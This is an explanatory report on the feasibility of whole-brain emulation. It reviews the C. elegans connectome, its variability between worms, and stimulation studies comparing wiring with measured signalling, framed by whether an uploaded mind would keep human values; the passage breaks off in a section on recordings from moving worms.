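# Whole-brain emulation: its feasibility, what the worm connectome shows, and whether an uploaded mind would keep human values

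## What whole-brain emulation means and what would have to be copied

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy works as the original did. Engineers would scan the brain, build a software model from the scan and run it on a computer. People informally call this "uploading", and an upload, or uploaded mind, is an emulation of a particular person. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

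Most of the field's terms come from two documents. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, set out a roadmap of the technologies needed to copy a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by a team under the physician Maximilian Schons, reviewed the progress since then and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

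Sandberg and Bostrom mention two motives for whole-brain emulation, a test bed for neuroscience and the economic effect of brains that people could copy. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a motive closer to AI safety. He first hoped that AI models which took their thought and behaviour directly from human brains would act more in line with human values, but he has since become less certain. That hope depends on whether anyone can build such a copy and whether human values would survive in it.

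### How neurons signal

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least as many glia, its other main type of cell. Neurons produce brief electrical pulses called spikes, or action potentials. When a neuron spikes, it releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter at its synapses, the tiny gaps where it meets other neurons. According to the Queensland Brain Institute, a single spike releases neurotransmitter at hundreds of synapses. About 80% of neurons release glutamate, which excites the receiving neuron and makes it more likely to spike. Others release GABA, which inhibits the receiving neuron, making a spike less likely. The receiving neuron adds up hundreds of inputs and spikes only if excitation exceeds inhibition by enough to reach a threshold.

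A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To predict what a connection does, a modeller also needs its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) and its strength.

Some neurons also connect through gap junctions, channels that let electric current pass directly between two cells, usually in both directions. These connections are faster than chemical synapses, and a rise in voltage on one side always produces a rise on the other. They can be hard to see in electron microscope images.

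Some neurons signal with spikes, which either happen fully or not at all, and others use graded signals, which vary in size with the input. According to *Reduced Ca2+ transient amplitudes may signify increased or decreased depolarization*, the roundworm *C. elegans* relies mostly on graded signals because it lacks the sodium channels that produce spikes in many other animals. Some of its neurons do spike, although biologists long thought that none did. They found spikes in a sensory neuron called AWA, and *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials* then reported two motor neurons that spike together to time the worm's defecation. A modeller therefore cannot use one type of digital neuron for the whole worm, even though it has only 302 neurons.

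Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, serotonin and the neuropeptides, that change how neurons respond. They act over seconds to hours and can spread well beyond the synapse, so a microscope image of the wiring does not show which cells they reach. In a cluster of about 27 neurons that drives a crab's stomach rhythms, every neuron and synapse can be modulated, and some visible synapses have no effect until a modulator strengthens them. Neuromodulators help govern motivation and emotion in all nervous systems, so an emulation that is supposed to care about things would be hard to build without them.

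Finally, activity can strengthen or weaken a synapse, one of the core principles in BrainFacts' *How Neurons Communicate*. The rules by which connections and neurons change with experience are called plasticity rules. A brain model whose connections never change is called a frozen-weight model, and it cannot learn. A frozen-weight copy of a person might answer questions much as that person would have on the day of the scan, but later experience would not change its connections.

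### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level functions. They use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causal workings that produce them, at some chosen level of detail.

A language model trained on a person's diary can imitate the writer, perhaps very well, but it has no access to memories that the diary omits. An accurate emulation of the writer's brain would have those memories, because it would reproduce the structures that hold them. The same goes for values. The diary model could repeat the principles that the writer put on paper, but it would have to infer a loyalty or a prejudice that the writer never mentioned.

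Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter definition in symbols. Let a system have an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that takes account of inputs I, and let a second rule g turn the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with state X and rules F and G simulates the system if, from a matching start, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if its states can also be paired one-to-one with the system's states so that F is the same rule as the system's rule f.

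No model of a brain is likely to pass the strict test for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A copy that meets this standard may sometimes act differently from the original, but only in ways the original might have acted too. So one surprising choice by an upload would not prove that its values had changed.

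### How much detail a copy needs

"Internal workings" could mean anything from brain regions down to atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Levels 1 to 3, the coarsest, cover abstract information processing, connections between brain regions, and the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 adds spikes. Level 5 adds the electrical detail of the cell membrane, such as ion channels and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Levels 7 to 9 cover proteins and their arrangement inside the cell. Level 10 models single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions.

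Simulating a brain in finer detail takes much more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works, because the physics of molecules is well known and the function of a whole brain region mostly is not.

In an informal poll, the workshop's participants leaned towards levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that a first emulation might need elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought a copy needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one individual's brain, and probably level 6 or deeper to capture everything the cells contribute. An informal poll of invited experts is weak evidence, and opinion has not converged since. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who builds tools for brain mapping, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no agreed idea of what "good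 enough" means. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls the accuracy a copy would need to preserve identity "absolutely unclear".

Whole-brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level between atoms and whole brains, the finer detail stops mattering to what happens above it. Physicists can predict the light of a laser without following every atom in it, and a programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its chips. In turbulent water, however, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so there is no level below which the detail can safely be ignored. If brains resemble turbulent water in this respect, whole-brain emulation is infeasible, as Sandberg and Bostrom accept. They note that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances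 do sometimes grow. That result is a reason to model every neuron, though it does not show that every molecule matters.

If scale separation holds, a team could emulate a brain without knowing why it is organised as it is. The team would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers also need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect. By the same reasoning, a team could have a working copy of a person and be unable to find that person's values in the code.

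### What a builder would need

Schons and his co-authors divide the work into three capabilities: recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, mapping structure by tracing neurons and synapses through images of dead tissue, and modelling. Modelling means writing equations for the neurons and setting the adjustable numbers in those equations, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a neuron takes to recover after a spike. Even one simple digital neuron has hundreds of these numbers.

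The 2008 roadmap divided the work differently, into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model. It did not list recording a living brain as a separate step, because Sandberg and Bostrom expected the scan to supply the model's settings. The 2025 team wants researchers to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, whose brains they can both map and record, and then apply those findings to larger brains.

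The team expects that, for physical reasons, recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer many of the settings in an uploaded person's neurons from that person's anatomy. In a 2026 review, which the University of Warwick summarises in *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues make the related point that a copy's fidelity depends on how much of one living brain researchers can measure over time, and that the number of simulated neurons is a poor guide to it.

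The 2025 report also has a test for whether a model is an emulation. It uses seven scales, each running from pure simulation to rich biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's website, gives the minimum for a "minimal brain emulation" on five of the seven scales (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Dimension | Low end of the scale | High end of the scale | Stated minimum |
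|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all neurons |
| Cell types | One type | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Diversity of cell types |
| Plasticity | Nothing changes | Connections grow and disappear | None stated |
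| Neuron detail | Units that do not spike | Neurons with several compartments | Point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several systems that interact, with feedback | None stated |
| Time resolution | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

The term "whole brain" has no fixed meaning either. The report sets the threshold at 90% of the brain's neurons, while its website sets it at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

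Under the website's wording, a model with fixed connection weights and no dopamine could qualify as a minimal emulation. That standard may be reasonable for studying how a fly feeds, but it is far too low for an uploaded person, who would need to learn and to want things. Schons's guide has a stricter standard, the "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, neurons with several compartments and a virtual body. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that no existing model contains even the shorter list of components he considers essential.

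A model can meet the criteria and still be inaccurate, because the criteria describe what it contains. The 2025 team treats faithfulness as a separate measure, which compares the model's predictions with data from the real animal. Suppose a modeller includes every neuron and synapse of a fly but guesses the synaptic strengths badly. The model would meet the criteria, but the virtual fly might still walk in circles. A model can also make good predictions without being an emulation, as the diary example shows.

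### Four questions about a copy

Discussions of uploading often run four questions together:

- Does the copy behave like the original?
- Is the copy conscious?
- Is it the same person?
- Does it have the same values?

Sandberg and Bostrom separate some of these in their list of success criteria. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other and would keep most of its memories and skills. They list filling a human social role, having the original's conscious experience, and being a continuation of the same person as separate achievements. The list has no criterion for values.

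This report is about how an emulation would behave and what it would value. Researchers could learn a good deal about both without settling whether the emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, David Chalmers holds that replacing neurons one by one with computer chips would leave experience unchanged, while Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it. One worry about identity is that the process would make a copy while the original person dies.

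A person's values, as the term is used here, are stable dispositions to care about, choose and approve of some things over others. Behaviour is the main evidence for them, but it is imperfect evidence. A copy might pass for the original at dinner with friends even if it had lost the original's commitment to refusing bribes, because the subject might never come up. It might also keep every commitment but behave quite differently, because someone who no longer eats or ages faces different choices. A copy could also start out with the original's values and lose them later. Value drift is any change in values over time, whether or not the earlier self would have approved.

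Short demonstrations of familiar behaviour are therefore poor tests of values. The 2025 report's scales for a model's outputs also cover learning over years and behaviour in situations unlike those used to build the model. When the team rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from every model.

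## Evidence from anatomy: the wiring diagram of the worm

Biologists have had a nearly complete connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm is about a millimetre long, and most are hermaphrodites, which have exactly 302 neurons. It is a good test of how much of the information needed to copy a nervous system anatomy alone can supply, because if a wiring diagram were enough, someone should have managed it with this animal by now.

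### Tracing the first map

Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, England, picked the worm in the 1960s. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), he wanted an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behaviour, and a nervous system small enough to describe down to the last synapse. He planned to find mutants that behaved oddly and then look for what had changed in their wiring.

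*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) describes how the team mapped the worm's wiring. Synapses are too small for a light microscope, so the team had to use an electron microscope, which works only on very thin slices of dead tissue. They cut worms crosswise into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices, and worked mostly by hand from about 8,000 prints. They labelled the outline of every nerve fibre on each print and followed it from one print to the next until they could connect it to a cell body. They then followed each fibre a second time and listed its synapses. A synapse joins two cells, so it should have appeared in two lists, and the team rechecked any that appeared in only one.

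The finished map had 302 neurons in 118 classes, about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, where a neuron meets a muscle. The work took 15 years. John White started in 1969 with a room-sized computer, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were too few, so he and the technician Eileen Southgate finished the map with coloured pens. Biologists later made the neurons of living worms glow with a fluorescent protein and compared their paths with the map. Emmons reports that they found one tracing error. The map was therefore remarkably accurate about the paths of the fibres, but this kind of check could not confirm thousands of individual synapses.

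The nervous system in the 1986 paper is a composite of several worms. White and colleagues had five overlapping runs of slices from different animals, none of which covered a whole worm. They combined four of the runs and used the fifth, from a larva, to check the result. One stretch of the rear body came from a male because they had no hermaphrodite slices of that region. They could match up the runs because the same neurons appeared in nearly the same places in every animal. They called the composite a "canonical" nervous system, meaning a typical one.

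### Later maps

The 1986 map also had gaps, notably in the connections of 58 motor neurons, the cells that drive muscles. Varshney, Chen and colleagues filled in most of these gaps in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (preprint 2009, journal article 2011). They went through White's images and handwritten notes, photographed some of the original slices again, and added or corrected more than 3,000 contacts. Their map covers 279 neurons, with 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 neuromuscular junctions. It leaves out the 20 neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, and three neurons that make no synapses with other neurons.

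Varshney and colleagues estimated that even this map was only about 90% complete. About 5% of the chemical synapses and probably many gap junctions were missing.

In 2019 Steven Cook, Emmons and others published maps of both adult sexes that included synapse sizes. The male has 383 neurons, and most of the extra ones are in its tail and control mating. Emmons's laboratory had mapped that tail circuitry in 2012, nearly doubling the number of known synapses in the male's nervous system.

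The 2019 work included a new reading of White's original images. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, report that this reading swapped the identities of several head muscles and recorded only one of more than 50 synapses onto another muscle. Two careful teams can therefore read the same images differently, so some of the apparent differences between worms may come from how people traced them.

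### How much two worms differ

Witvliet and colleagues took more precautions against this problem. They mapped the brains of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites at ages from hatching to adulthood. "Brain" here means the nerve ring, a dense band of fibres around the pharynx, together with a neighbouring cluster of cells. Three people independently marked the chemical synapses in each brain, and the team kept only those that at least two had found. They left out gap junctions because they could not identify them all.

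The number of synapses grew from about 1,300 at hatching to about 8,000 in adults. The overall shape of the brain hardly changed, and most new synapses formed where two cells already touched at hatching.

About 43% of the connections between cells were not conserved from worm to worm. These connections tend to have few synapses. In adults they averaged 1.4 each, compared with 6.6 for the stable connections, so they held only 16% of all synapses. When the team compared only adults (two of their own and White's original), about half of the connections varied. Earlier work had put the reproducibility of the wiring at more than 75%, a figure that Varshney and colleagues repeat. The new result is higher than that when counted by synapse, with about 84% of the wiring shared, but lower when counted by connection, with only a little over half shared.

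Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least. Those from neurons that release neuromodulators varied most, perhaps because these chemicals spread widely and do not need to be released at a precise location.

These worms had the same genes, food and temperature, so their differences must have come from chance during development or from small differences in experience. A model built from the canonical map could at best behave like a typical worm, and copying a particular worm would require scanning that worm. The same must be true of people, whose brains record far more experience.

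It is less clear whether the variable connections matter. Witvliet and colleagues think that differences in wiring probably affect behaviour, but they did not compare the behaviour of the worms they mapped. We cannot tell from the images whether the thin connections are mostly accidents or hold part of what a worm has learned. A copy could get some of them wrong without much effect if they are mostly accidents, but if they hold learning, a copy without them would lose what was individual about the original.

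### One circuit from touch to movement

The map's clearest success concerns a simple reflex. A worm backs away from a light touch on the head and moves forward after a light touch on the tail. Emmons describes how Martin Chalfie and John Sulston worked out the circuit.

They began with a group of neurons that run just under the worm's skin and contain unusually large microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes. The position and structure of these cells suggested that they sense touch. When Chalfie and Sulston killed the cells with a laser, the worms stopped reacting to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair.

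The wiring diagram showed that touch cells in the head connect to the circuit for backward movement, and touch cells in the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement. In each circuit, a few "command" interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) control a set of motor neurons that drive the muscles along the body. Other motor neurons inhibit muscles, which helps the body bend in waves. Chalfie used the diagram to predict which interneurons served each direction, and further laser experiments confirmed the predictions. "The connectome was absolutely critical," Chalfie says in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*.

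Mutant worms provide separate evidence that this wiring matters. Worms with a faulty *unc-4* gene swim forward normally but curl up instead of reversing when touched on the head. White found that some of their backward motor neurons had grown into the right places but received input from the forward command neurons. The loss of this one behaviour thus coincided with a change in the wiring of a few cells.

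Even for this reflex, the diagram was not enough by itself. Chalfie and Sulston used it to choose which cells to kill, then learned what those cells did from the effects of killing them. The method also works best on short paths. Most of the worm's other behaviour depends on the nerve ring, where the neurons are so cross-connected that a signal could get from almost any neuron to almost any other in a few steps. For example, a worm following a chemical trail to food turns more often when conditions get worse, but the timing of each turn seems random, and a list of connections does not include the probability of a turn.

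### The missing numbers

A modeller who starts from the 1986 map does not know whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is, or how quickly its effect rises and fades. Suppose that each of the 5,000 chemical synapses needs just one number for each of these: a sign, a strength and a time constant. Then

5,000 × 3 = 15,000

numbers are missing before the modeller has described a single neuron. With the 6,393 synapses of the later map, the total is 19,179. Each gap junction also needs at least a conductance, which measures how easily current passes through it, and that adds 600 to 890 more.

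The neurons also have unknown properties. A worm-simulation researcher, writing in Asterisk in 2025, mentions how much charge a cell's membrane can store, the threshold at which the neuron fires, and how that threshold shifts as the animal learns. If each neuron needed 100 numbers to describe it, the 302 neurons would add about 30,000 unknown values, not counting the rules of plasticity.

Some of these unknowns are probably not independent, so the count somewhat overstates the problem. The 8,000 or so synapses in an adult worm's brain make up only about 1,900 connections. If all the synapses in a connection behave alike, a model with three numbers per connection would need fewer than 6,000 numbers, instead of the 24,000 needed for three per synapse. Neurons of the same class may also share electrical properties. A modeller could test these two assumptions only by measuring living cells.

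Anatomy and genetics can supply rough values for part of the list:

- **Strength.** Larger synapses are probably stronger, and Emmons treats size as a proxy for strength. Witvliet and colleagues found that simply counting the synapses in a connection gives much the same picture as measuring their size. But both measures are anatomical, and neither is a recording of how strongly one neuron drives another.
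- **Sign.** Electron micrographs of the worm do not reveal it. Varshney and colleagues made what they call a "rough guess" from the genes that show which neurotransmitter a neuron uses. The guess is rough because one transmitter can excite some cells and inhibit others, depending on their receptors. For motor neurons, biologists could also borrow from *Ascaris*, a ten-centimetre worm that lives in pigs. It has similar motor neurons, and they are large enough for electrical recording.
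- **Time course, electrical properties and plasticity.** The images say very little about these. A picture of a neuron does give its shape, which affects how signals travel along it, but dead tissue has no voltages to measure.

At some synapses, the image may not even show which neuron receives the signal, because the sending neuron touches two others at the same spot. Varshney and colleagues counted both. Witvliet and colleagues simulated how the transmitter would spread and divided the synapse between the possible receivers accordingly.

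For a long time, researchers measured the electrical properties of neurons mainly by patch clamping, which involves attaching an electrode to a single neuron. The Asterisk essay puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once. Projects that simulate the whole worm, such as OpenWorm, have therefore had to guess many of the electrical values or tune them until the model behaved properly. More recently, biologists have begun to measure how signals travel through living worms.

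### Signals outside the wiring

White and colleagues warned in 1986 that their images would not show some signals, including those carried by neuropeptides. These neuromodulators are small protein-like molecules, and each can affect any cell it reaches that has a matching receptor.

To map this second network, biologists need to know which peptides activate which receptors, and which neurons make each peptide or carry each receptor. In 2023 Isabel Beets and colleagues reported 461 matching pairs of peptides and receptors in the worm. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) combined this kind of information with gene activity data to draft a map of which neurons could signal to which.

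A matching peptide and receptor make a signal possible, but they do not determine when the first neuron releases the peptide, how much of it reaches the second neuron, or how the second neuron responds. The peptide map is therefore missing its own set of values.

These signals can also change what the ordinary wiring does. In the crab's stomach circuit, Eve Marder of Brandeis University and others have shown that certain neuromodulators can switch a neuron from the rhythm that squeezes the stomach's exit to the one that moves a set of internal teeth, with no change in the wiring. According to Scientific American, a prediction from wiring and synaptic strengths could therefore be completely wrong if the modeller does not know which neuromodulators are present.

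### Was the map worth its cost?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, which comes to about $5 million for 302 neurons. White felt that a 1983 talk on the wiring "went down like a lead balloon", and Emmons writes that for years nobody tried to make another map like it.

The argument became public in 2012, when some neuroscientists wanted to map much larger brains. Anthony Movshon of New York University argued against them in a debate at Columbia University, using the worm as his example. He granted that biologists had built many elegant experiments on the worm's map. But he said they still had no comprehensive model of how its nervous system produces its behaviour, and that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything".

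Worm biologists disagreed. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University told Scientific American that the connectome had helped biologists learn much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours. Shawn Xu of the University of Michigan, whose work identified four light-sensitive neurons in the worm, which lives in the dark, said that nearly every study of the worm's neurons and behaviour had benefited from the connectome. Oliver Hobert of Columbia compared it to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not when or where they are driving.

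The two sides agree on most of the facts but apply different tests. The worm biologists ask whether the map led to better experiments, and the touch circuit is strong evidence that it did. They are hardly neutral, since their own research depends on the map, but Bargmann also opposed a crash programme to map large brains, arguing that scientists were "not quite good enough at reading them". Movshon asks whether the map explains how the animal works as a whole, and on that test the worm connectome still falls short. Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour remain incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons are still unknown.

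Whole-brain emulation has to pass Movshon's test because an emulation must produce the animal's behaviour, not just suggest experiments to try. The cost of mapping is becoming a weaker objection. Teams have since mapped whole fly brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues put recent work on young zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron. They also report that most connectomes still lack detailed molecular information, such as the types of receptor at each synapse, and that nobody can yet reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure.

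## Evidence from recording and stimulating the worm's neurons

Biologists can measure some of the numbers missing from the wiring diagram by watching living neurons. *C. elegans* is transparent, so they can record and stimulate neurons deep in its head using only light.

### Watching neurons with light

When a neuron becomes active, calcium flows into it. In calcium imaging, biologists give worms a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film the brightness of many neurons at once. In optogenetics, they add a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that a flash of light activates the neuron. *Simultaneous optogenetic manipulation and calcium imaging in freely moving C. elegans* (Shipley, Clark and colleagues, 2014) describes an instrument that did both in a crawling worm, using software to follow the animal and aim the light at selected neurons.

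For years, biologists who filmed the worm's whole brain could seldom tell which neuron was which. In 2021 Eviatar Yemini and colleagues introduced NeuroPAL, a strain of worm whose neurons fluoresce in several colours in a fixed pattern. A person names each neuron by comparing its colour, position and size with a reference atlas.

Once biologists had the neurons' names, they could compare recordings with the connectome, and they found no correlation. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, some neuroscientists could not believe this, while others thought it as natural as the difference between hardware and software. An independent team got the same result a year later. But these comparisons covered only neurons that happened to be active, and two neurons can be active together because a third drives both.

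Calcium imaging is also slow. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* that recent recordings take two to four images of the whole brain per second, whereas a fast synapse acts within tens of milliseconds. So the images often cannot show which of two closely linked neurons responded first.

Biologists can also record only about a third of the worm's 302 neurons at once, according to *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*. Combining recordings from several animals helps, but Kinger's team could reliably identify only 231 neurons across 21 worms. Cells that glow dimly or sit in crowded clusters are the hardest to identify. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* adds that no method has yet recorded single spikes in more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

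### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton University stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time to find out which neurons influence which (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). The team held 113 worms still with a drug and tiny plastic beads. The worms stayed awake, and their feeding organ, the pharynx, kept pumping. Every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, a laser activated one neuron, mostly picked at random, while a microscope recorded the others. The laser spot was about the size of a neuron. When the team moved it four thousandths of a millimetre off target in a test, the neuron did not respond.

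The flashes lasted half a second or less, and the team chose them to produce modest responses, similar in size to those that smells produce. Afterwards they used the NeuroPAL colours to identify the neurons they had stimulated and recorded.

In this way they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Each pair consists of one stimulated neuron and one that might respond. They measured some pairs once and others as many as 59 times.

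They then compared each response with recordings made without any stimulation. They called a pair "functionally connected" if the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test, with about 5% of the accepted connections expected to be false positives. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed. The team used a separate test to identify pairs with no connection, and many pairs passed neither test, so the other 94% can't all be counted as unconnected.

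About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, since inhibition shows up only if the receiving neuron is already active.

Two neurons can be functionally connected without a synapse between them. For example, if neuron A excites B and B excites C, stimulating A may activate C. The measurements include every route a signal can take, including loops back to the starting neuron.

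Responses also varied a good deal. The same stimulation might activate a neuron in one trial and leave it silent in the next, and sometimes the response changed sign. Randi and colleagues suspect that the worm's internal state, its recent history and differences between individuals all contribute. The added genes also made the worms sluggish, with average crawling speeds of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

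### How well the wiring predicted the responses

Some results fitted the wiring diagram. Neurons joined by a direct synapse were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell with each extra synapse on the path between them. The neuron SAADL inhibited the neuron OLLR, as biologists had predicted from the genes the two cells use.

But in a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse, the second neuron consistently did not respond. Other neurons responded strongly even though a strong response seemed unlikely from the wiring.

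Synapse counts ignore indirect routes between neurons, so counts alone would not have tested the map fairly. Randi and colleagues therefore built a computer model of the network. They took synaptic strengths from the connectomes, guessed from gene activity whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and used standard assumptions about timing. They then injected current into each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones.

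Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger real ones. Across all pairs, however, the agreement was poor. The team scored it with a standard measure:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The anatomical model scored below 0, so guessing the average would have been more accurate. Even a best-fitting line could score below 0 because the team required it to pass through the origin.

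The guessed strengths and signs of the connections might have caused the mismatch. For example, the neuron AFD can inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because of a neuropeptide. So the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that wrong assumptions about timing, or about how neurons combine their inputs, would also have lowered the agreement.

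### Signals that bypass the synapses

Neuropeptides, which can act without a synapse, were an obvious possible explanation for the mismatch between the responses and the wiring. Neurons release them from small packets called dense-core vesicles. Worms with a defective *unc-31* gene have trouble doing this, so the team repeated the experiment in 18 such mutants. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected than in normal worms, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring.

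The neuron RID is the clearest case. It has only a few weak synapses onto other cells, but stimulating it activated three types of sensory neuron that, according to the anatomical model, should not have responded. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them pass through weak synapses found in only one of four mapped worms.

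The team then searched for other pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, and found 53. Signals between some of these pairs arrived in under a second, about as fast as signals through other functional connections. Neuropeptides can therefore act much like ordinary neurotransmitters, in addition to having slower effects.

The 53 pairs are candidates for purely "wireless" signalling. The true number is probably higher, because a peptide signal that runs alongside a synapse would not show up in this search. The mutants' responses still disagreed with the anatomical model, so peptide signalling explains only part of the mismatch. Such signals may also work unusually well in the worm because peptides have only a tiny distance to travel. In a larger brain, diffusion might be too slow.

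The team also tested whether their measurements could predict which neurons tend to be active together without stimulation. Synapse counts alone predicted this poorly, and the anatomical model did somewhat better. The measured responses predicted it best, and they already include the effects of sign, strength, timing and peptides.

### Later analyses from the same laboratory

Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, asked whether the wiring map and the measured signals at least share the same overall organisation. They sorted 188 head neurons into "communities" with similar connection patterns, once by wiring and once by functional connections.

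| Feature | Wiring | Measured signals |
|---|---|---|
| Connections among the head neurons | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Communities | 20 | 6 |
| Left and right members of a matching pair | 38 times as likely to share a community as not | Twice as likely to share one as not |
| Flow from sensory neurons towards motor neurons | Clear | Not noticeable |
| Best-connected neurons | Mostly interneurons | A mixture of sensory, motor and interneurons |

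The neurons of the pharynx formed their own community in both networks, which makes sense because very few synapses link them to the rest of the nervous system. Most other communities did not match. The overlap scored 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance. Only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, belonged to the best-connected group in both networks.

Neurons that the laboratory had measured more often also tended to have more functional connections. This could distort the comparison, though Dvali and colleagues found that it did not fully account for the hubs. Some mismatch was to be expected anyway, because the wiring map lists only direct connections, while the measurements also include signals that pass through other neurons along the way. The result is good evidence against inferring a neuron's influence directly from its position in the map, but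 much weaker evidence that the wiring is unimportant.

Matthew Creamer, Leifer and their colleagues tested the wiring more directly in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024). They fitted a new model to the stimulation recordings. In outline, it works like this:

next activity = W × current activity + stimulation + noise

Here W is a table of connection strengths. The computer could set any strength for a pair of neurons with a synapse between them, but had to set every other pair to zero. The model is linear, so doubling a stimulus doubles its predicted effect.

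The team tested the fitted model on worms they had not used to build it. Its accuracy in predicting the responses was 92% of the limit set by how reproducible the measured responses were. Adding connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve its predictions of the stimulation experiments, and scrambling the connectome made the model much worse.

This narrows the gap considerably. It conflicts with the earlier paper less than it might seem to, partly because the 92% is relative to what was reproducible. If responses in one group of worms predicted those in another with a score of 0.50, a model at 92% of that level would score 0.46, which is far from perfect. The anatomical model in the earlier paper also used strengths chosen in advance, whereas Creamer and colleagues learned theirs from the recordings. Since the 2023 team had tried fitting strengths too, its simplifying assumptions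 probably account for some of the difference.

The comparison with scrambled wiring is encouraging, but it depends on how the team set the model's other parameters. Liu (2026) warns in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that real wiring can have an unfair advantage if modellers tune those parameters to suit it and then reuse them for the scrambled versions.

The model's success without extra connections is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 team's results from stimulating RID. Creamer told The Transmitter that wireless signalling may account for only a small part of the total and still be very important for a particular connection. Alternatively, the model may send a signal through a chain of synapses when a peptide carries it in the worm. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved in the work, noted that only the model "knows" where the causality comes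 from. Researchers could check by silencing a neuron halfway along a proposed route.

Kinger and colleagues inferred connections from ordinary recordings, without giving their method any anatomical information. Their results matched the connectome better than those from existing methods. However, they had to assume that the same circuit operates in every worm, and neurons missing from a recording can still distort the inferred connections between the recorded ones.

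### Neurons in moving worms

Steven Flavell's laboratory at MIT recorded neurons in worms as they crawled, fed and turned, because a worm that cannot move shows little of its normal behaviour. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, built a statistical model of how each neuron's activity relates to the worm's behaviour. They then identified the neurons and made an atlas of how they encode behaviour across the connectome.

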